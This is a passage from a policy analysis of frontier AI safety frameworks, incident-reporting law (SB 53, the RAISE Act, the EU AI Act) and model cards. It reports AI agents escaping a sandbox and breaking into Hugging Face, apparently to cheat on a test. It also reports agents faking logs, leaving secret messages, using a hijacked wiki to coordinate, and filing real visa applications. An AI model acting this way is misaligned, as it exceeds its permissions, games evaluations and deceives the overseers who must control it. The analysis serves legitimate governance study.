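Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which it defines as able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and clearly leads its rivals, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its rivals with such models can make that argument, it will hold back until it matches them. Neither promise covers the common case, in which several companies are close together and some are careless.

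Anthropic (2026) explained the change in a post published the same day. The company had expected its thresholds to produce clear warnings, but the test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. Yet a long laboratory trial did not settle whether the risk was high. The federal government had done little, and political attention had shifted to competitiveness. Some safeguards planned for later models also looked impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

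In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund accept much of this reasoning. They point out that the old pledge always had an escape clause. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened it to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. They think it better to drop a promise openly than to keep one the company would not honour. But they expect the change to make the release of a dangerous model more likely, and they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse.

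The pledge was weaker than many people believed, but it still had value, because a company that used the escape clause would have had to defend doing so in public and, under its own policy, press the US government to act. Anthropic has replaced the pledge with a Risk Report, published every three to six months, which covers some models used only inside the company and explains why it went ahead. The report gives outsiders more information than before, though Anthropic writes it and outside review is compulsory only in narrow circumstances. In April 2026 the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, the power to request such reviews, according to Anthropic (2026).

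On Anthropic's reading, SB 53 did not prevent the change, because the 30-day rule on justifying changes applies to the company's legal framework and the pledge was in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. That reading can be challenged, because the voluntary policy is also a documented protocol for managing catastrophic risk, which is close to the law's definition of a framework. SB 53 has no rule for a company with two such documents.

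The law did help to keep some subjects covered. Version 3.0 leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons and no longer mentions cyber operations, but Anthropic's compliance framework covers all three, as SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk effectively requires.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI made the same split on 28 May 2026. It called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach and presented a new Frontier Governance Framework as the document for specific legal duties (OpenAI, 2026). The new document is both OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code of Practice.

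Complying with both sets of rules has strengthened OpenAI's safety framework in places. OpenAI dropped its persuasion category in 2025, but its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers harmful manipulation, an overlapping risk, because the Code requires signatories to address it. The new section is thin. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it.

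The document also says OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards reduce the risk enough. California did not require this rule, which reflects the Code. But SB 53 binds a company to its own framework, so California may now be able to enforce a promise written partly for EU regulators. OpenAI still decides what risk is acceptable, so a breach would be hard to prove unless its own staff had recorded that the risk was too high.

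The voluntary framework came under pressure two months later. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was developing. Another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face in July. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI concluded in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework.

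The changes announced so far make the rules stricter, particularly during training. OpenAI now monitors all training and evaluation runs in which models at or above a set capability level use tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

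### Did enforceability make companies promise less?

The dates count against a simple version of the claim. Anthropic widened its escape clause almost a year before Newsom signed SB 53, and OpenAI added its clause about rivals five months before. xAI and Google DeepMind also revised their frameworks before the signing, though only by weeks. Companies could still have made the later revisions in anticipation of the law, since the California and New York legislatures were considering bills through much of 2025 and the EU's duties began that August.

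The split into two documents is better evidence that fines were not Anthropic's chief worry. Once the company had a separate compliance framework, its liability under SB 53 for breaking its own rules came mainly from that document, so avoiding fines gave it little reason to rewrite the voluntary policy. In explaining its decision, Anthropic complained of too little regulation, though it might not admit it if fines were the motive.

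Competition explains more of the changes. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic all have provisions that make their obligations depend partly on what rivals do. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Companies also tended to revise a promise when it was about to restrict them. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework after its models had reached medium risk in that category, and xAI removed thresholds that Grok 4 had passed. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, but added that this was becoming harder to rule out. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its framework removed that threshold, along with the duty to make a formal safety case on crossing it. Anthropic says its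 earlier thresholds were badly drawn. The ambiguous results for biology support this explanation, and evaluation science had not improved enough to show where the thresholds should be. But any company that revises a threshold only as it approaches it can give the same explanation. xAI and Google DeepMind gave no clear justification for their changes, so their motives remain unknown.

SB 53 permits such revisions and requires companies to publish reasons only for changes to the framework the law requires. This gives companies an incentive to keep their most demanding promises elsewhere.

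### Enforcement so far

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came from the Midas Project, a private watchdog group. In February 2026 it alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the framework required those safeguards only in narrower circumstances. Such disputes are hard to resolve when the company both wrote the rule and interprets it.

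On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, in California's largest case against an AI developer over safety. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's public nuisance statute and its Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, but not SB 53.

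Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. He also accuses the company of breaking its own internal policies and obstructing his investigation. He says OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The court has not yet ruled on these claims.

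The case matters for voluntary commitments because the Unfair Competition Law does not depend on any AI statute. A blog post, pledge or policy labelled voluntary can be evidence if it was likely to mislead the public, so companies that move their ambitious promises out of the legal framework can still be liable. The older law also lets a court that finds a public nuisance order the defendant to end the danger. SB 53 lacks that remedy and instead provides fines when a company breaks its own rules.

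The Unfair Competition Law also has limits. A company that openly withdraws a promise, as Anthropic did, has not obviously deceived anyone, and a vague aspiration is harder to prove misleading than a specific claim about present practice. The nuisance claim avoids these problems because it concerns the danger itself, not what the company said about it.

OpenAI's public account emphasises the steps it took after the attack, including the pauses, stricter isolation of test environments and wider monitoring. In its August post, OpenAI said it had concentrated monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and conceded that the monitoring did not cover every run in which models used tools. This may help the state, although incomplete monitoring does not by itself prove that earlier statements were misleading. Two days after the suit was filed, the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*,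 which describes safeguards from training to release. According to that document, frontier training now runs without live internet access.

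## Incident reporting

An incident reporting law must specify which events a company has to report after something goes wrong, to whom and how quickly. The EU and California already require such reports from frontier developers, and New York and Illinois will from January 2027. The American definition of a reportable event is narrow. California officials concluded that it did not cover the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, the best-known loss of control so far.

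### Databases, pledges and proposals

The first public records of AI incidents came mostly from people outside the companies that built the systems. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies and advocacy groups, launched the AI Incident Database in 2020, and anyone can submit an entry. It holds more than 2,000 reports, most of them news stories about harm from AI products already in use. Its definition of an incident includes events that nearly caused harm, but the database has few near misses from inside companies because these rarely reach the press.

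In the White House commitments, the companies promised to "work toward" sharing information about risks, but they did not specify which events would trigger a report, when it would be due or which office would receive it.

Researchers proposed that developers report confidentially to trusted people in government and industry, covering near misses and foreseen dangers as well as actual harm. One model is NASA's system for pilots and other aviation staff to report close calls confidentially. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) cites that system alongside the AI Incident Database. The memo also describes federal bills to create a government database. One of them, the Secure AI Act of 2024, had a companion bill in the House, but Congress passed neither.

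*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a working definition of an AI incident that includes both events that caused harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. The paper notes that, as of July 2025, experts had not agreed on a definition and only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI. California joined them that September with SB 53.

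### What the laws require

The three state laws define a critical safety incident identically. In the bill text from the Illinois General Assembly, it is any of these four events:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
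4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The EU's term, "serious incident", is broader. The AI Act's definition covers any incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death, to serious harm to health, property or the environment, to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or to a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025).

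The table shows who must report what, to whom and by when. The wording of Article 55 comes from act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, and the wording of California's section comes from the legal database Counsel Stack. The New York entries rely on *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

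| Rule | Who reports | What counts | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
| EU Code of Practice, Commitment 9 | Providers of such models that sign the Code | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | As for Article 55 | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
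| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | National market surveillance authorities | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement; 10 for a death; 15 otherwise |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
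| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | State emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours from having facts that support a reasonable belief; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |

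Under the 24-hour rule, the company must tell the authority best suited to the danger, such as the police, instead of the office that receives ordinary reports. For Illinois, the bill's text and the sponsor's statement on the law's signing, Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, both give a deadline of 72 hours, though some secondary accounts give a different one.

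Articles 55 and 73 share a definition but impose separate duties. Article 73 concerns AI systems in uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring or medical devices. The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 (2025) does not cover reports about general-purpose models. The EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), so Article 73 applies to little for now. The Code's exact deadlines bind only companies that sign it, while Article 55 requires the rest only to report "without undue delay".

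The two 72-hour periods also start at different points. In New York, the period starts when the developer "determines" that an incident took place, which could be after weeks of investigation. In Illinois, it starts once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one did, even if it is still investigating.

In a state report, a developer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and may add to the report later. California and Illinois exempt the reports from their public records laws. California's emergency office must send the governor and legislature an anonymised summary each year from 1 January 2027, and Illinois must produce one from 2029. Until these summaries appear, the public has no official count of reports or confirmation that companies have filed any.

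### How the definition narrowed

Early descriptions of the state bills suggested much broader reporting than the final definition requires. In a 2025 California Senate press release, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, gave "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of what companies would have to report. Under the law as passed, a loss of control counts as its own category of incident only if it kills or injures someone. A major cyberattack that hurts nobody usually counts only if it causes more than $1 billion in damage.

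New York's change is easier to trace because its legislature had already passed a broader list of reportable incidents. According to the National Law Review's summary, the June 2025 version covered the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorised use of a frontier model. It also covered a model acting on its own without a user's request. An event did not have to injure anyone, but it had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The March 2026 amendment replaced the list with California's four categories.

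The state frontier laws cover fewer kinds of incidents than the voluntary practice. A wrongful arrest after a mistaken face match belongs in the AI Incident Database, but the laws do not cover it. They also exclude most near misses, because three of their four categories require harm that has already happened.

A narrow list of reportable incidents makes it clear when companies must report and protects a small state office from a flood of minor events. But Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that filing a few sentences takes little effort, so the law could require it for many more events and keep the narrow list for more onerous disclosures. They also argue that if companies must report only deaths or massive damage, officials will learn little they don't already know. That objection is persuasive, because officials would hear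 about an AI model killing 50 people even without a confidential report.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well agents running on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, could carry out cyberattacks. Its researchers had turned off the classifiers that normally block risky cyber activity and placed the agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access.

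The agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet. Fortune (2026) reported that they then broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find information that would help them cheat on the test. They took over a server, collected passwords and access keys, and spread through several internal systems over a weekend, according to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026). METR later found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

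No reporting law brought this incident to light. Hugging Face detected the intruder, shut it out and published an account on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI said it learned of the problem only after that disclosure, and on 21 July it announced that its own test was the source. The research groups METR and Redwood Research later published more detail because OpenAI let them investigate. Their access was limited, the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. They examined only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident.

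#### California's threshold

On 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson later said the law was not meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

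Snow's conclusion is plainly right for the three categories that require harm, because no one was hurt and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth category, deception, is harder. Arnold and Llerena tested the attack against each part of it in July, before METR had reported:

- **Deception of the developer.** The agents had got round OpenAI's restrictions, but the public did not yet know whether they had tried to hide it.
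- **Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.** This was arguably met, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill on a set task, not to provoke an attack on a real company.
- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** They thought this the hardest to satisfy, since an attack with limited financial cost and no injuries is a long way from mass casualties.

METR's findings change the first answer. The agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks much more like deception of the developer. The third part is still the obstacle. One argument for reporting is that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk expressly includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and hundreds of agents had just carried one out. But the company would also have to accept that the event showed a greater risk of more than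 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage, and a company that preferred not to report could reasonably deny this.

The attack therefore exposed a problem with the category. A developer has no duty to report until it knows whether its model was deceptive and whether the event shows a greater risk of catastrophe. Often only an investigation can answer those questions, and a major purpose of reports is to prompt investigations.

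The 72-hour reporting deadlines in the New York and Illinois laws would not have applied to the attack, even if the laws had been in force, because it fell outside the definition of a reportable incident. The June 2025 version of New York's law might well have covered the attack as a failure of controls or as autonomous behaviour, if officials accepted it as evidence of increased risk. Wiener told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would also have covered it.

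Data-protection law covers some of these events. HSF Kramer notes that a breach of personal data is reportable under UK and EU law even when no human attacker was involved. But that duty falls mainly on the organisation that held the data, so the report would cover the victim's losses rather than the model.

#### What OpenAI told the EU

OpenAI notified EU authorities of the incident, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Lawyers disagree about whether it was required to. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by the think tank cep, cites Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The test was internal, and OpenAI said an unreleased model was chiefly responsible.

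There is also a good argument that the Act applied. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear whether the exclusion applies when a model escapes a contained test and affects real systems. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the attack was reportable, but warn that future incidents may not be. If the Act did apply, OpenAI's position was clearer under the Code than under California law. The company has signed the Code, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, whether or not anyone is hurt.

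The AI Office judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Anthropic's case involved a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The requests cover security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). They carry more weight than the original notices because, since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider that supplies incomplete information.

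OpenAI also filed an EU incident report after its agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki. They posted there about 18,000 times over two months to pass messages to one another, until outside researchers found them. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* quotes a Commission spokesperson who confirmed the report but would not say when it arrived. The date matters because the agents took over the wiki in the spring and OpenAI confirmed the incident publicly only on 5 September. But a Commission spokesperson said OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, which involved RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The same article notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

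### Proposals to widen the duty

OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 on 21 August 2026. It was the first major AI lab to seek changes to the law, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

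The word "could" is a more important change in the request than the extension to unreleased models, because SB 53's incident definition already covers unreleased models above the compute threshold. The state's report form includes a question about whether an incident involved internal use. Adding "could" would bring in near misses and remove the need for death or injury. The proposal is still narrow. It would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not agents that take over an abandoned wiki to talk to each other, because such a site may hold nothing confidential. It also would not cover a model that deceives its own developer without touching anyone else's systems.

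GovAI's brief, by Zaheed Kara, goes further. It makes seven recommendations to American states and the EU:

1. Make companies report near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace actions to the agent responsible.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
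6. Pilot safe harbours, which give legal protection to companies that report early and candidly.
7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first recommendation would close the gap that Snow described, and the third responds to the limits OpenAI placed on METR. Both would work poorly without the fifth, because an investigator cannot reconstruct what agents did if the company has deleted the logs.

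The sixth addresses a company's strongest reason to say little, which is that a frank report of what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew would help a plaintiff or prosecutor. The worry is real, because Attorney General Bonta announced an investigation of the attack and then sued OpenAI over it in November 2026. But a safe harbour could shield careless companies as well as unlucky ones. GovAI's suggestion of a pilot is sensible, since nobody yet knows how much more companies would disclose in return for the protection.

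These proposals all focus on a few large developers. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that a compute threshold is the wrong test for agents, whose danger also depends on their tools, autonomy and where people use them. It cites a University of Toronto demonstration that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The original developer of such a model may never see the incident, so Matias and Zhang want reporting duties to extend to others in the supply chain.

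### Federal steps in October 2026

The federal government took up incident reporting after Anthropic disclosed a series of errors in its testing. In one, a model had to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. In another, a model sent Philadelphia police a false tip in July. Anthropic detected the tip only in late September and told the police in early October.

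The White House's new task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that AI companies "must immediately disclose" such incidents and quickly repair any damage. At its first formal meeting, days later, it assigned Emil Michael, the War Department's under secretary for research and engineering, to work out how companies should report. A day later, three federal agencies published practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation of AI agents. They were the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's standards body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes these steps and the agencies' definitions.

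The agencies define a "control incident" as a significant action that an agent takes without instructions and that breaches the limits its operator set on the task or weakens the operator's ability to oversee it. The definition applies even if no one outside the company is affected, but it excludes cases in which an outsider's instructions were the main cause. The attack on Hugging Face, the wiki takeover and the visa applications appear to fit the definition. A control near miss is an event that made such an incident reasonably foreseeable or imminent. The practices call for tamper-resistant logs, preserved evidence, root-cause analysis and stronger controls before the system runs again, and include channels for reporting to the three agencies.

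These practices are voluntary, unlike the state and EU duties, and no federal statute on frontier AI backs the White House's "must." On the five-step scale, the practices reach step 2 only when a company promises to follow them, while the state duties, though narrow, are at step 4.

SB 53 could give federal guidance legal force in California. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's and it is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal document instead of the state rule, and any failure to meet the document's standards becomes a violation of SB 53. If California designated the agencies' practices, a company that chose this route would be legally bound by a much broader definition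 of an incident than the state's. Companies could still choose the narrower state rule.

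## Model cards and transparency reports

Developers publish a model card when they release a model, before anyone knows what may go wrong with it. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws requiring a similar document. But these laws don't require developers to report how often a model fails for different groups of people, which was the main concern of "Model Cards for Model Reporting", the paper that introduced model cards.

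### What a model card was for

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed releasing every machine-learning model with a one- or two-page record. Eight of the nine authors were at Google, and they presented the paper at a conference in January 2019. They were responding to cases such as commercial face-recognition systems that made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women. Developers had sold such systems with very little information about which groups they worked well for, and people discovered the errors only after the systems were in use.

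"Model Cards for Model Reporting," by Mitchell and colleagues, proposed a card with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. The quantitative section was to give results separately for each relevant group, such as women or older people, and then for combinations, such as older women. The paper compared this with drug trials, for which the US Food and Drug Administration has required results by age, race and gender since 1998.

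"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes two sample cards. The first, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, shows why it matters to test combinations of traits such as age and sex. When the program reported that an older man was smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. For men as a whole, the problem was instead that the program missed more of their smiles, so a developer who looked only at that group could have overlooked the false reports for older men. The second card covers a program that scores comments for toxicity. Version 1 did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did better, which is a good reason to publish a new card with each version.

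Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards for readers ranging from engineers and companies choosing a model to policymakers and people affected by a model's decisions, who might use a card to seek redress. They made some allowance for business secrets, asking companies that could not describe their training data in full to give at least its distribution across groups. They acknowledged that a card is only as reliable as its creator and doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones. They recommended outside audits as one complement to cards.

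### System cards and the White House pledge

The 2019 model card template suits a program with one task. A developer can break down a smile detector's error rates by age, but no single error rate covers a chatbot that writes code, translates and answers medical questions. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for standard reports of test results, notes that the template predates general-purpose models and has no dedicated place for safety evaluations.

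Developers of large language models instead wrote system cards, which cover both the model and the safeguards around it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, still discussed bias, along with disinformation, weapons and cyberattacks. By 2025, Anthropic was reporting its uplift trials on biological weapons in the system card for Claude Opus 4.

In the White House commitments of July 2023, AI companies promised public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores how well they kept that promise on seven items taken from its wording. The items are capabilities, limitations, appropriate uses, inappropriate uses, safety evaluations, societal risks, and the adversarial testing a company used to decide whether a model was fit to release.

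Fairness and bias, the main subject of the 2019 model card, were now part of societal risks, one of the seven items. Across all eight commitments, the companies scored 53% on average, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. Wang and colleagues gave a company each point if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024, so the scores do not show whether a report came out in time to be useful.

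Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025 but did not publish a model card until mid-April. Google explained that the release was experimental and that documentation would follow. The pledge set no deadline, so Google could say that it had kept its promise despite the delay. For about three weeks, people were using the company's most capable model without a published account of its safety tests.

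### The EU's version: documents for different readers

The AI Act spreads the contents of a model card over several documents. Under *Article 53*, every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. It must also give information to downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own products. It must publish only a summary of the content used for training. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the first two duties but must still publish the summary.

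Two annexes to the EU AI Act list what model documentation must include. The list for authorities, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*, covers the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters, training data, computing power and energy use. Providers of models with systemic risk must also include their evaluation methods and results, and describe any adversarial testing. The list for downstream providers, in the European Commission's *Annex XII*, focuses on what they need to integrate the model, such as its input formats and required software.

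The Code of Practice turns most of this into a questionnaire. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* marks each field for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers, and can give them the same information at different levels of detail. The AI Office may learn the amount of training compute to two significant figures, national authorities only its order of magnitude, and downstream providers nothing. The form recommends about 200 words on intended uses and lets the provider list restricted uses instead.

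The form has a field for steps taken to address bias in the training data, but none for how well the finished model performs, either overall or for particular groups. Article 53 mentions evaluation results, but the annex gives details on them only for models with systemic risk, which the Code covers elsewhere.

Under the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), the AI Office doesn't automatically see signatories' completed documentation forms. It must ask for particular items, give a legal basis and purpose, and request only what is strictly necessary for its work. Signatories keep each version of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market and normally answer downstream providers' requests for more information within 14 days. They are only "encouraged to consider" publishing any of the documentation. The Open Data Institute's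 *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency?* objects that many more people need easy access to it.

For models with systemic risk, signatories must also write a safety and security model report and submit it to the AI Office before the model goes on the market. This is the most demanding of the documents. According to METR, it must justify why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, explain how the company identified and reduced them, and describe any part independent outside evaluators played. As with frameworks, the public gets at most a redacted summary.

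Article 13 of the EU AI Act still calls for some results by group. It requires the instructions for a high-risk system, such as one used in hiring, to cover performance for specific groups of people where appropriate. This is close to what Mitchell and colleagues wanted, but the duty applies to the system, not to the general-purpose model inside it. The EU has postponed this duty along with other high-risk duties.

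### The American version: a short public report

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the part of SB 53 that governs frameworks and transparency reports, lets a developer comply by publishing the required information in a larger document, "including a system card or model card". The New York State Senate's text and the Illinois General Assembly's contain the same clause. Article 53 of the EU AI Act and its annexes do not use the term "model card". The states therefore recognise the format without requiring it, and a company that already publishes system cards can add any missing information to them.

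Every frontier developer must publish seven items: its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages the model supports, its types of output, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Only large frontier developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the involvement of outside evaluators. A smaller frontier developer can therefore comply with a few lines that don't mention safety and give readers less information about the model's failures than the 2019 sample card for a smile detector did.

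In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced that SB 53 would codify the companies' voluntary commitments and require them to publish their "risk evaluations in redacted form". The final act requires only summaries of those evaluations. The Future of Privacy Forum lists the removal of testing disclosures among the ways SB 53 became narrower than SB 1047. New York's amended law, by contrast, requires a public transparency report, which its original bill did not.

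State law requires a company to publish its transparency report before or when it deploys a model, so it could not wait three weeks, as Google did. Calling a release experimental would probably not avoid this requirement. New York's definition of deployment excludes giving a third party access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model, and Illinois adds research to that exception. A company could use the exception for a small group of testers, but would struggle to apply it to an app open to ordinary users.

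The requirement is less clear for updates. A substantially modified model needs a new report, but each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether a change is substantial. Mitchell and colleagues wanted a new card with every release, and their toxicity example shows how much a model's errors can change between versions.

The state laws partly address the concern about dishonest model cards by banning false statements. But the ban covers only statements about catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework, so it doesn't apply to misleading claims about bias, even in the same system card, although general consumer law might. In Illinois, auditors will also check that large developers published the required reports.

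| | 2019 model card | EU technical documentation (Article 53 and the Code's form) | EU safety and security model report (Code) | State transparency report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Yes, with uses outside its scope | Yes, or a list of restricted uses | Yes | Yes, with general restrictions |
| Training data | Yes; at least its distribution across groups | Sources, size, selection and cleaning; separate public summary | High-level description | No |
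| Performance by group | Yes, including combinations of groups | No; only steps against bias in the data | Not required | No |
| Catastrophic-risk assessment | No dedicated section | Not in the form | Yes, with reasons why the risk is acceptable | Summary, from large developers only |
| Outside evaluators | Optional mention of external review | No | Yes, any involvement | Extent of involvement, from large developers only |
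| Who receives it | The public | Authorities on request; downstream providers | AI Office, before the model goes on the market | The public, on the company's website |
| What the company may withhold | No fixed rule; proprietary details may stay private | Recipients must keep it confidential | Public gets at most a redacted summary | Trade secrets and material affecting cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or that other laws protect; the company must explain redactions |

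The shift from fairness to catastrophic risk happened partly because a general-purpose model has too many uses for one table of error rates. But legislators also chose it. The White House pledge was written for the same kind of model and still covered societal risks, while SB 53 limited its assessments to catastrophic risk. Some performance reporting was also still feasible. California already requires developers to list the languages a model supports, and could have required them to report how well the model performs in each.

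The second shift, from public documents to confidential ones, is mainly European. There is a good case for confidentiality about dangerous capabilities, because a detailed account of how a model came close to helping with a weapon could help someone make one, and a company may be more candid with a regulator than in a document its rivals can read. The case is much weaker for intended uses or sources of training data. Because of this shift, the AI Office can learn far more about a model than any American state can, but the law guarantees the public more information in California than in the EU. Companies that publish full system cards in Europe do so by choice (step 2 on the five-step scale), while California law requires at least the short version (step 4).

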